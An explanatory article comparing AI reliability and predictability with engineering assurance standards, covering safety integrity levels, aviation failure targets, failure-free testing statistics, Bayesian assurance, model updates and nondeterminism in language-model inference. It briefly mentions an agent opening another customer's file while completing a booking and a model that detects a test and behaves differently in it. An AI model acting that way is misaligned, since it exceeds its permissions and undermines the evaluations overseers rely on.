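# Predictability and reliability of AI systems compared with engineering assurance standards

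## What reliability, predictability and assurance mean

Reliability engineering is the practice of estimating how often a system will fail and reducing that rate. In aviation, nuclear power and railway signalling, the builder must show that a system will fail rarely enough, and in ways the builder has foreseen, before it carries passengers or guards a reactor. For most AI systems now in use, developers have instead reported an average score on a test set, and users learn from experience how far to trust the results. Whether an AI system could meet the engineering requirement depends on the evidence and on what "reliable", "predictable" and "assured" mean. These words name different properties, and a system can have one without the others.

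### Language models and agents

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. The software around the network then picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again, until the answer is complete. Engineers call this sampling. A different token near the start can change the rest of the answer, so the same question may get a right answer one time and a wrong one the next. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the software favours the most likely tokens, and at zero it always picks the most likely one.

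Even at temperature zero, a model's output is not fully repeatable. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, used that setting wherever the provider allowed it, and repeated runs of the same task still came out differently. The causes they list include the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round numbers, so this order affects the last digits, and it can depend on how many other requests the server is handling.

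An agent is an AI model that carries out a task by taking a series of actions with software tools. It might look up a booking, read the airline's policy, issue a refund and write to the customer. After each action, the surrounding program feeds the tool's result back to the model, which produces the next action. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, focus on the reliability of this loop because it can fail even when each individual output looks plausible. The agent can pick the wrong tool, rely on stale memory, skip a check, retry endlessly or hand over to a person too late. In one of their examples, a maintenance assistant retrieves a superseded procedure, the language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it, making the wrong repair even though no component of the system has broken.

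### The three parts of a reliability claim

Reliability is the probability that a system performs its intended function under stated conditions for a stated period or number of demands. A demand is an occasion when the system is required to act. Pan and colleagues draw reliability as a triangle whose corners are a definition of failure, an operating envelope and evidence. A figure such as "95% reliable" means little without all three.

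A failure is any outcome or action that departs from the system's specification or from what its users had reason to expect. A pump's failures are usually obvious, but a general-purpose language model has no specification to check against. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) lists this first among the long-standing problems that such models expose. Somebody therefore has to decide what counts as a failure. Pan and colleagues include unacceptable conduct as well as wrong results, so an agent that books the right flight after opening another customer's file has failed. They also count a correct answer that rests on unsound reasoning as a failure, and a justified refusal to answer as a success.

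Those last two choices could reasonably have been made differently. A user who needed an answer may well regard the refusal as a failure, and the rule about reasoning is hard to apply because, as they concede, the reasoning a model writes out may be constructed after the fact. The choices also change the measured failure rate. Suppose that in 100 runs an agent gives 90 right answers, four of them through an unauthorised action, declines to answer six times and is wrong four times. Its failure rate is 4% if only wrong answers count, 8% if the unauthorised actions count too, and 14% if the refusals are also included.

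The operating envelope is the set of inputs, users, tools and conditions that the claim covers. A driverless car's envelope may be certain streets in dry weather. An agent's envelope has to include its tools and how they behave. Pan and colleagues would also include the changes in context and the deliberate attacks that the operator expects.

Evidence comes from tests before release and from monitoring and incident analysis afterwards. It holds only while conditions stay materially the same. The developer has to record any new prompt, model, tool or workflow and retest whatever it affects.

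Pan and colleagues use the example of driverless cars that four companies tested on California's public roads between December 2017 and November 2019. They count a failure as a disengagement, meaning an exit from autonomous mode. Waymo recorded 224 disengagements and Zoox 58, but Zoox's rate was about seven times Waymo's, at 0.593 per thousand miles compared with 0.083. Calculating a failure rate requires knowing the miles, hours or requests over which the failures occurred. The definition of failure also limits the result, because disengagements are not crashes and the count excludes dangerous driving when the safety driver does not intervene.

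Probability applies to software failures as well as hardware failures. The classical statistics of reliability were developed for physical events, such as a relay failing because a part gives way. Software has no parts to wear out, and Littlewood (1996) argued in *Evaluation of Software Dependability* that its failures always come from design faults. These faults are present from the start, but nobody knows which inputs will trigger them or which inputs the program will receive. The time of the next failure is therefore uncertain, even for a program that behaves identically on every run. A language model adds further uncertainty because the outcome can vary even when the input is known and fixed.

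### Three senses of predictability

People call a system predictable when the same input always produces the same output, when an observer can forecast what it will do, or when it signals that it is likely to fail. The first property is called consistency, so predictability here means that a system's behaviour can be forecast, whether by people, other software or the system itself.

A system can be consistent and still be hard to predict. A program that computes a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file, gives the same fingerprint for the same file every time, but nobody can tell the fingerprint of a new file without running the program. Similarly, a neural network with all its randomness removed repeats its mistakes exactly on the same inputs, but this does not help predict its answer to a new question.

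*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* offers a definition that accommodates such cases. Start with a set of forecasting methods, limited by some budget of data and computing power. Each method estimates the probability that the system will succeed in a given case, and incurs a penalty when the result comes in. The system's unpredictability is the lowest average penalty that any method in the set can reach:

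unpredictability = min E[S(p̂, v)]

Here p̂ is the forecast, v is the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), S is the penalty, E is the average over cases, and the minimum runs over the forecasting methods. A common penalty is the Brier score, (p̂ − v)². In principle, a deterministic system has zero unpredictability if computing power is unlimited. In practice, perfect forecasting may be impossible, so a system's predictability depends partly on the forecaster and the tools they use.

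The paper describes six imaginary driving systems that all have the same average performance, 62.5%. One does worse as roads get more winding and another as fog thickens, and a simple formula with one variable predicts the performance of each well. For two others, no simple formula using those variables works. The average score does not show this difference, which would matter to a passenger about to set out for the mountains.

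An agent that fails every task in the same way is useless, even though it is perfectly consistent and has an unpredictability of zero, the best possible value. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* therefore calls for both high performance and low unpredictability.

If an agent succeeds on 90% of its tasks and its failures fall at random, the best forecast is a 0.9 chance of success every time, which gives an average penalty of 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09. If another agent has the same success rate but fails exactly when a task involves, say, dates in a foreign format, the penalty drops to zero once somebody spots the pattern, and users can keep such tasks away from it. Users can't avoid random failures this way. Someone who needs the same task done correctly ten times in a row has a 35% chance of getting that from the random agent (researchers write this quantity pass^10).

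Rabanser and colleagues capture part of the difference between predictable and unpredictable failure by scoring consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails at a task scores 1, one that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that fails at random on a tenth of its runs scores 0.64. They conclude that an agent that fails unpredictably on a tenth of its tasks may be useful as an assistant if a person reviews its output, but still be unacceptable working alone.

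Consistency is how similarly a system behaves across repeated runs under identical conditions. Robustness is how well its performance holds up when the wording, tools or surroundings change in ways that should not matter. A customer-service agent that handles "cancel my subscription" correctly on every attempt but mishandles "end my plan" is consistent but not robust.

The remaining sense of predictability is how well a system indicates when it is likely to be wrong. Many models can attach a confidence figure to an answer, and these figures can be judged on two separate qualities, calibration and discrimination. Confidence is calibrated when it matches the actual success rate, so 80% of the answers a model marks as 80% certain should be right. Discrimination is how well the confidence figures separate successes from failures. Rabanser and colleagues measure it by pairing each success with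 each failure and counting how often the success had the higher confidence.

Confidence scores should be calibrated, and they should also separate correct answers from wrong ones. An agent that succeeds on a random 90% of tasks is perfectly calibrated if it reports 90% confidence on every task, but those scores don't help a user decide which results to check. Another agent might overstate its confidence in every answer and still rank the answers well. Its scores would be misleading, but the ranking would help a user decide which half to review. It also matters when the confidence score is collected. Rabanser and colleagues collected it after the agent had finished the task, when a user could still hold back a report but could not recall a payment.

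Good forecasts, whoever makes them, can partly make up for a lack of robustness. An operator who can tell in advance where a system works can restrict it to those cases, which *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* calls the validity envelope. For example, a driving system that struggles on winding roads becomes more reliable, with no change to the system itself, when its operator restricts it to straight roads, but it can then make fewer journeys.

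### Failures per demand and failures per hour

Engineers measure how often systems fail in two ways. A smoke alarm may wait years before it has to work, so the natural measure is the probability that it fails when needed. For a system that controls something continuously, such as an aircraft's flight controls, it is the number of failures per hour. Human error probability is calculated similarly, by dividing the number of errors in a type of task by the number of opportunities for error.

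IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, sets failure targets either per demand or per hour. It applies to safety functions, such as one that shuts a valve when pressure in a vessel rises too high, and its targets cover only dangerous failures. According to Intertek's *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026), a function that faces at most one demand a year is in low-demand mode and has a target per demand. A function that faces more demands, or that works continuously, has a target per hour. Each target falls into one of four bands, called safety integrity levels (SILs).

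| Level | Low demand: probability of dangerous failure per demand | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

These figures appear in a 1997 draft of the standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), and Intertek gives the same ones from the 2010 edition. Rabanser and colleagues wrongly put SIL 4 at a dangerous-failure probability below 10⁻⁵. A function reaches SIL 4 when that probability is below 10⁻⁴, and 10⁻⁵ is the lowest value that may be claimed for a single system. According to the IEC draft, this was the limit of what relatively complex systems could achieve at the time.

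The two columns agree at about one demand a year, which is where the modes divide. A year has 8,760 hours, so a function that meets one demand a year and fails on one in a hundred of them fails roughly once in a million hours. AI systems usually operate far from that demand rate, where the two columns give very different results. An agent that handles 1,000 requests an hour and fails dangerously on one in 10,000 would appear to meet SIL 3 if judged per demand. But it meets far more than one demand a year, so the hourly column applies. The agent fails dangerously once every ten hours on average, and that rate of 10⁻¹ per hour is 10,000 times too high even for SIL 1.

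Engineers may claim higher reliability for two systems that back each other up than for either one alone. If each system fails on one demand in a thousand and the failures are independent, both fail on one demand in a million. This calculation doesn't hold under correlated failure, the tendency of systems to fail on the same inputs. Copies of the same language model can be expected to fail this way.

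### Where the targets come from

A reliability target starts from the harm that people will tolerate. For a low-demand function, Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* divides the tolerable rate of the hazard by the rate of demands (h/d). Suppose a vessel would over-pressurise once every five years without intervention, and its owner can accept one accident in 10,000 years. The shut-off function may then fail on at most 0.0001/0.2 of its demands, or 5 in 10,000, which is a SIL 3 target. If the owner improves the process so that pressure rises dangerously only once in 50 years, the function can fail on up to 5 in 1,000 demands for the same accident rate, which is a SIL 2 target. The required reliability therefore depends on the function's setting, and better protection elsewhere can lower it.

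Under the IEC draft, for a continuous function with a fixed mission and no possibility of repair, the engineer divides the acceptable probability of failure over the mission by the mission's length. A 1 in 10,000 probability over 200 hours gives 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is SIL 2.

Aviation has the best-known reliability limit, 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, or once in about 114,000 years of continuous flying. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, applies this limit to each catastrophic failure condition separately, though it is often mistaken for a limit on crashes of the whole aircraft. A failure condition is catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the airplane. Milder conditions have looser limits, on the order of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour for those that could seriously injure or kill a few people and 10⁻⁵ for those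 that significantly reduce safety margins.

The 10⁻⁹ figure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s the British Civil Aviation Authority took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours. It estimated that roughly a tenth of them came from the aircraft's systems, which left 10⁻⁷ per hour for all system failures together. Checking that total across every hazard proved impractical, so the authority assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁹ per hour. All three inputs were round numbers, and two were guesses. The FAA has kept the figure because aircraft designed under it have had an acceptable record, but it warns against reading too much into it. A calculated 10⁻⁹ does not satisfy the rule if experience indicates that the failure can happen, and no single failure may lead to catastrophe, however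 low its calculated probability. No one demonstrates 10⁻⁹ for software by measurement, and aviation instead grades software by how rigorously its makers developed it.

### Assurance

Assurance is the work of establishing justified confidence that a system will behave as claimed. It is separate from reliability, because a system may be extremely reliable without anyone being able to show it. In 1996, Littlewood doubted that flight-control software could achieve a rate as low as 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, and thought it a more serious problem that nobody could verify that rate even if the software achieved it.

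The protection software of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, shows how the gap between achieving reliability and demonstrating it can decide a requirement. The original target was a probability of failure below 10⁻⁴ per demand. Littlewood recounts that people involved began to worry about whether anyone could demonstrate such a level. A new safety analysis of the whole reactor then found that 10⁻³ would be enough, with no change to the software. Littlewood judged that engineers could probably reach this level and could in principle check it.

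An assurance case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system meets a stated claim under stated operating conditions. When the claim concerns safety, engineers call it a safety case. Pan and colleagues propose a version for AI called a "reliability case", which they want developers to write before giving a system more autonomy. It lists the system's intended function, operating conditions, definition of failure, measurements, tests and monitoring. It also lists the changes to the model, its data or its tools that would make the evidence out of date.

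## How much testing a claim of high reliability needs

The most direct evidence for a reliability claim is a long series of tests without a failure. The lower the claimed failure rate, the longer the series must be, and the strictest targets require far more testing than anyone can run. Developers can test AI models faster by running thousands of copies at once, but several of the assumptions used to calculate the required amount of testing are harder to satisfy for these models.

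### What a clean record supports

Suppose a system fails on each demand with an unknown probability p, and testers try it on n demands picked at random from those it will meet in use. If the runs are independent, it passes them all with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The testers look for the value of p at which a clean record would be a one-in-twenty fluke:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. Since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small,

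p ≈ 3/n

If a system completes n test runs without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure probability is below about 3/n. If the true probability were higher, fewer than one such test series in twenty would have no failures. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug companies use the rule to set an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that no patient in a trial had.

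The table applies the rule to three claims, at an illustrative price of $1 and one minute per run.

| Claimed failure probability | Clean runs needed (95% confidence) | Cost | Time on one copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 300 | $300 | 5 hours |
| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | $30,000 | 3 weeks |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | $3 billion | 5,700 years |

SIL 4, the strictest level, requires a low-demand safety function to have a failure probability below 10⁻⁴. An ordinary testing budget can cover enough runs to show this if each run is this cheap. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reports that an annex to IEC 61508 sets a stricter requirement of 300,000 failure-free demands for SIL 4 at 95% confidence. The number is higher because the annex uses the strict end of the SIL 4 band, 10⁻⁵.

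A system has to be much more reliable than claimed to have a good chance of passing. One that only just meets the claim, failing on 1 demand in 10,000, has only a 5% chance of completing 30,000 runs without a failure, while one that fails on 1 in 100,000 has a 74% chance. If testers decide in advance to allow one failure, they need about 47,000 runs to support the same claim. But if they repair the fault, they have to start the test again, because the earlier runs tested a different program.

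After the British regulator had licensed the Sizewell B reactor on other evidence, engineers tested its protection software on a large, statistically representative set of demands. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) reports that the results supported, with high confidence, the revised target of 10⁻³ failures per demand. A similar claim at 99% confidence takes about 4,600 demands without a failure.

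### Why aviation's target is out of reach

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked out what the strictest targets would take. The two NASA researchers modelled a program that receives K inputs an hour and fails on each with the same small probability p. Over a mission of t hours, the probability of at least one failure is

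P = 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ 1 − e^(−Ktp)

A flight-control program receives about ten inputs a second, or 360,000 in ten hours. For the probability of failure during a ten-hour mission, P, to be no more than 10⁻⁹, the probability of failure per input, p, has to be about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. The mean time to failure is then about 10¹⁰ hours. Testers can divide that time among several copies running at once, but they would still have to wait a very long time for even one failure.

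| Copies on test | Expected wait for the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

One failure gives only a very rough estimate of the rate. Testers would need about three failures to distinguish this program, with acceptable error, from one that fails ten times as often, and that would take 342 years on 10,000 copies. Butler and Finelli's target is ten times stricter than aviation's usual 10⁻⁹ failures per flight hour, but demonstrating even the aviation figure with 95% confidence would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one copy. The same arithmetic limits what test mileage can prove about a driverless car.

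### Why finding and fixing faults does not rescue the method

Developers normally repair a program when it fails, and the gaps between failures get longer. Reliability growth models fit a curve to those gaps and use it to estimate how reliable the latest version is. If developers could trust the curve when extrapolating to very high reliability, they would not have to test the final version for billions of hours.

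Butler and Finelli tried this on six programs from an earlier NASA experiment. In one of them, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 with one bug removed to 0.0008 with six removed. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target once developers had removed 23 bugs. But by then each remaining bug would cause failures so rarely that finding the 23rd alone would take 340,000 years of running the program. For the other five programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. These figures rest on the generous assumption that the trend holds far beyond the data. Since the 1970s, researchers have looked for a general model of how software failures become less frequent, but they have not found one, according to Shape of Code's *Good enough reliability models* (2024).

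Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found the same slowdown at ordinary levels of reliability. They analysed failures from the testing of a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total running time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They explain that some faults cause failures more often than others, and these turn up first. The remaining faults are harder to find, and removing them improves reliability less.

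Data from large IBM systems fit this explanation. About a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, calculates that removing a hundred such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2. The number of bugs fixed is therefore poor evidence of reliability.

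A fix can also introduce a fault worse than the one it removes, but most growth models assume that every fix works or that the bad ones average out. Littlewood and Strigini point to evidence that some large systems eventually stop improving because the next fix is as likely to damage the program as to help it. The only way they saw to be confident in a fix was to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure, so fixing faults doesn't remove the need for long testing.

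In 2011 the two returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and found their basic message still valid. They also corrected a common misreading, that they had set a fixed limit, often given as 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ failures per demand, beyond which no one could validate software. They had set no such limit, and thought it absurd to apply one to every system, since the limit depends on the system, the evidence and the money available.

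### How much prior belief can add

Testing is not the only source of confidence. An assessor may already have reasons to trust a program, such as its simple design or its developer's record. Bayes' theorem combines a prior belief of this kind with the test results. Littlewood and Strigini first considered an observer who has almost no prior view of the failure rate and sees t₀ hours without a failure. For this observer, the probability of surviving another t hours is

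t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After a program runs for 1,000 hours without failure, it has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 and about a one in a thousand chance of running another million. After so short a test, an observer can be 50% confident that the program will last a million hours only if they were nearly that confident beforehand. In one example, the observer must start out 46% sure, and the test raises this to 50%.

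A developer's past success rarely justifies such a strong belief. If a method has worked on all n earlier projects and the assessor knows nothing else, the expected chance that it works on the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 11 in 12 after ten projects. Even this figure assumes the new project resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure similarity for software.

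Experts also find it hard to state a complete belief, with a probability for every possible failure rate. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop and colleagues introduced, asks the expert for much less. The expert might be 99% confident that the failure probability is below 0.0005, and the method assumes the worst about everything left unstated. Let y be the claimed bound and x the doubt. In the worst case before testing, the system fails with probability y if the expert is right and fails every time if the expert is wrong. The probability of failure on the next demand is then at most

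x + y − xy

In the example this is 0.0105, about twenty times the claimed bound, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% doubt. Without any tests, an expert who wanted to use 10⁻³ in a wider safety calculation would need 99.91% confidence in a bound of 10⁻⁴.

Just 50 demands without a failure reduce the figure from 0.0105 to 0.00057, because they rule out systems that always fail. Further testing without a failure never brings it below 0.0005, because the expert expressed no belief about lower values. A lower figure requires the expert to state a stricter bound or give some probability to the software having no faults.

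Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, applied the method to the SIL 4 limit. Their assessor starts out 75% confident that the software fails on at most 1 demand in 100,000, and wants to be confident that it fails on at most 1 in 10,000. The worst case places the other 25% just above the limit, so after n clean tests the confidence is

c = 0.75(1 − 10⁻⁵)ⁿ / [0.75(1 − 10⁻⁵)ⁿ + 0.25(1 − 10⁻⁴)ⁿ]

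This reaches 95% after about 20,500 tests, about a third fewer than the 30,000 that the rule of three requires. The reduction comes from the assessor's fairly strong prior belief that the system meets a much stricter level.

This reduction in testing depends on the tests being sound. When Salako and Zhao allowed the assessor some doubt about whether the runs were independent, confidence rose at first and then fell as more tests passed without failure. Even very good software should fail eventually, so an extremely long record without failures starts to suggest that the tests are too easy or that failures are going undetected. In some of their scenarios, the assessor is more confident after a few isolated failures than after none.

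This decline does not occur if the software might be perfect, because perfection would also explain an endless record without failures. Salako and Zhao consider perfection possible for a simple reactor protection system but not for driverless cars, which rely on machine learning. Perfection is no more plausible for a language model, so running more tests cannot resolve an assessor's doubts about the tests themselves.

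### Testing AI models faster than real time

Butler and Finelli noted an exception to their conclusion. Testers can run many missions' worth of inputs in a short time if each mission contains few inputs and each input can be tested quickly. At a tenth of a second per test, the expected wait for a failure at the 10⁻⁹ mission target is 31.7 years for a system with one input an hour, but only 16 days for a system with one input a month. They doubted that this would help in practice, because systems that receive inputs less often usually do more work on each one, and checking an answer often takes longer than producing it.

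Language models fit the exception much better than flight computers. An agent may get only one request an hour from its user, and testers can run many copies without building machines of their own. If a test takes a minute and 10,000 copies run in parallel, the wait for a failure at the same target drops to about two years. At $1 a run, the testing would still cost $10 billion, because running copies in parallel doesn't reduce the total cost. The price of a run therefore matters more than its speed. A model that sorts short messages might cost a hundredth of a cent per message, so 3 billion runs would cost $300,000.

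At that price, the number of runs is no longer the main obstacle. Littlewood and Strigini observed in 2011 that faster computers made very long simulated tests feasible, and that the doubt was then about whether the test equipment and the marking of results could be trusted.

Daniels and Tudor, who reject most statistical claims about software, object that running a million copies for an hour is different from running one copy for a million hours. They describe a program that mishandles 29 February. If started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for about 35,000 hours before failing, and a million copies run for an hour on any other date would all have passed. The example shows how easily testers overlook an input such as the date, but not that failure probabilities are meaningless, since a test that sampled dates properly would have included leap days.

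The objection is weaker for a language model that answers short, separate requests, because each conversation starts with the same network and no memory of the last. It is stronger for an agent that keeps notes between tasks or works for days, because a thousand short tests will not show what happens when errors build up in its memory.

### Marking the answers

The 3/n bound assumes that the testers recognise every failure. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) describes a test set-up in which one processor core could run a control algorithm about a million times a second, but only 320 times a second when it also checked whether each output was correct. At that rate, it could still complete in four hours the 4.61 million tests needed to claim a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ with 99% confidence. The checking program worked from a formal specification,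 which most tasks for language models lack.

For some AI tasks, a program can check the result, for example by comparing a database with the state it should be in after a refund. For others, a person or another model marks the result, such as the tone of a letter. At five minutes an answer, people would need 2,500 hours to mark 30,000 runs. Models are faster, but Zhao warns that both human and model judges can be noisy or biased.

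The effect of marking errors depends on their pattern. If a marker misses a random fifth of failures, the upper bound on the failure rate rises only from 3/n to 3.75/n. If it misses every failure of one type, such as invented legal citations that look genuine, no number of clean runs can put a limit on how often that type occurs. A marker that wrongly rejects one good answer in a thousand will raise about 30 false alarms in 30,000 runs, and somebody has to review each one before the testers can call the record clean.

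### Matching the inputs to real use

Reliability depends on which demands arrive and how often. Engineers call this distribution the operational profile. Zhao writes the failure probability as a sum over possible demands x:

failure probability = Σ O(x) P(x)

O(x) is 1 if the system fails on input x and 0 if it does not, and P(x) is how often x occurs in use. A language model can answer the same input differently each time, so O(x) becomes the probability that it fails on x. Suppose a model fails on 1% of questions about dates and on 0.01% of everything else. A user who asks about dates 1% of the time sees a failure on about 1 request in 5,000. A user who asks about them half the time sees one on about 1 in 200, so the model fails about 25 times as often for the second user.

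A benchmark score therefore does not give a failure rate for any particular user. Many benchmarks consist of deliberately hard tasks, which are useful for finding weaknesses but do not resemble anyone's daily work. Zhao notes that testers who know how common each kind of case is in practice can oversample the hard ones and then weight the results by their real frequency. For a general-purpose assistant, those frequencies vary between users and over time. Attackers make the failure rate even harder to estimate because they choose inputs that are likely to cause failure. A model that detects a test may also behave differently in it.

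A small safety margin cannot make up for a small mismatch between test conditions and actual use, because software can behave quite differently on two nearly identical inputs. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* therefore concludes that assessors cannot relax the conditions slightly and accept slightly less confidence in return. For AI systems, it is safer to narrow the claim to uses whose inputs the developer has recorded.

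### Counting independent runs

A language model's output varies, so testers can learn something by running the same task more than once. Repeating 1,000 tasks 30 times each gives 30,000 runs, and the repeats are informative when failures come from chance during sampling. If the model consistently fails certain tasks, the repeats add little. In the extreme case, where each task either always passes or always fails, the testers have only 1,000 independent observations, and the bound on the failure rate is 0.3% instead of 0.01%.

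Failures often depend on the task. *LEAF* (2026) tested models that control robots, and gave fresh agents tasks that had already ended in failure. Two such runs had the same outcome in 54 of 60 pairs with Claude Opus 5.5, and in 52 of 72 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. Some of that agreement is chance, since two runs that usually succeed will usually match, but the repeats clearly did not provide 60 or 72 independent pieces of evidence. *FIRE* (2026), a study of methods for making agents more reliable, avoids counting repeats as independent by averaging the attempts at each task and treating the task as the unit of analysis.

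*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) treats each call to a model as an independent trial and projects the number of failures in sustained use. This is reasonable for repeated calls with one prompt, but the resulting failure rate applies only to that prompt. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) also assumes independent trials in its definition of reliability, but each trial is a new task drawn from the user's profile, which better matches a claim of high reliability.

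Agents can also break the independence of test runs by changing the environment they act on. If the first run deletes a file or fills a booking system, the second run faces a different task. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the usual estimates of pass@k and pass^k are valid only when earlier attempts leave the environment unchanged, so testers have to reset it before each run.

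### What a model update does to the evidence

Failure-free runs are evidence about the version that produced them. In Zhao's sum, an update does not change P(x) but can change O(x) for any demand. The new version may be better on average and still fail on inputs that the old one handled. With conventional software, an engineer can sometimes show that a change affects only one module. Retraining a neural network can change all its weights, so there may be no unchanged part to which the old results still apply.

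The old record still has some value if there is good reason to think the new version is no worse. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced…*, extended conservative Bayesian inference to this situation. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives figures for a related case, a driverless car that moves to new operating conditions. The assessor wants a failure probability below 10⁻³ and is 90% confident that the new conditions are no worse. With 200 clean scenarios in the new conditions and none from the old, confidence in the claim is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old conditions raises it to only 89.9%, and beyond that it levels off, because more evidence from the old conditions cannot remove the doubt about whether that evidence applies.

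Aircraft makers face a milder version of this problem, since test flights are a tiny fraction of the flights a new type will make. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) suggests that certification need only justify the first six months with a small fleet. Six clean months then support the next six with a larger fleet, and so on. A developer could release an AI agent gradually too, but the method relies on the software staying the same while the record grows. If the developer replaces the model every three months, a 10⁻⁴ claim takes 30,000 new clean runs each time, or 120,000 a year, unless separate evidence shows that the replacement is no worse.

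## Experiments that run the same task many times

Repeating the same tasks is a poor way to prove a low failure rate, but it measures consistency directly. Researchers have found that AI agents often succeed on one run of a task and fail on the next, even with settings that should remove randomness.

### Why identical requests get different answers

Random sampling makes answers vary at any temperature above zero. The variation that remains at temperature zero starts with rounding, which makes a total depend on the order in which numbers are added. For example, on an ordinary computer, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because rounding loses the 0.1, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

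A server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the order of additions changes with the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is. Many engineers assumed that the order varied because the processors inside a graphics chip finish at unpredictable times, but *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, rejected this explanation. The operations that compute a language model's output rarely depend on which processor finishes first, and multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times gave identical results.

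*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a chip adding four numbers, a, b, c and d. If a request runs alone, two processors share the work and compute (a + b) + (c + d). If four requests arrive together, each processor handles whole requests and adds the numbers in sequence, ((a + b) + c) + d. Rounding can make the two totals differ in their last digits. When two tokens have almost the same probability, that difference is enough to change which one ranks first. The user cannot see the other requests, so the change looks random.

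Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the open-weight model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are correct, so responses can differ in wording without differing in quality.

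### What it costs to remove the variation

The lab then rewrote the operations so that they add each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, a property called batch invariance. With this change, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds after tuning.

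Later that month, the developers of SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, built on this method (LMSYS, *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, 2025). The slowdown can be greater on a busy server. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed determinism forced its whole batch through the slower operations and cut throughput by 56%. The paper suggests this may be why operators mostly use deterministic inference for debugging and verification.

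Zhao and colleagues measured performance losses of up to 74% from batch invariance and found a faster method. Their system keeps the fast operations but always gives them inputs of the same shape. It processes each prompt alone, then generates the answers in batches of a fixed size, filling any empty places with padding. In one test, a generation step took 19.4 milliseconds with standard software, 88.4 with batch-invariant operations and 32.6 with their system.

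The guarantee covers only one combination of hardware, software version and number format, so moving to new servers can still change a model's answers. *Vosti* (2026) points out that, besides the arithmetic, the parts of the server that schedule requests and store partial results must be deterministic, since they determine what the arithmetic operates on.

### How a small difference changes an agent's result

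An agent rereads its own earlier output at every step, so one different token changes the input to everything that follows. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) compares two runs in which the model Qwen3-32B, at temperature zero, had to add a method to the web framework Django. The first 93 tokens were identical, and then the runs diverged. In the first run, the model wrote that it would search for the relevant class, searched a single file, put the new method in the wrong place and broke the program. In the second, it wrote that it would check the source code, searched a whole directory and succeeded.

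One pair of runs cannot prove that the wording caused the failure, because later tokens could have varied anyway. But early divergence is typical. For another model, DeepSWE-preview, the median pair of runs diverged at token 5 at temperature 1.0 and at token 56 at temperature zero.

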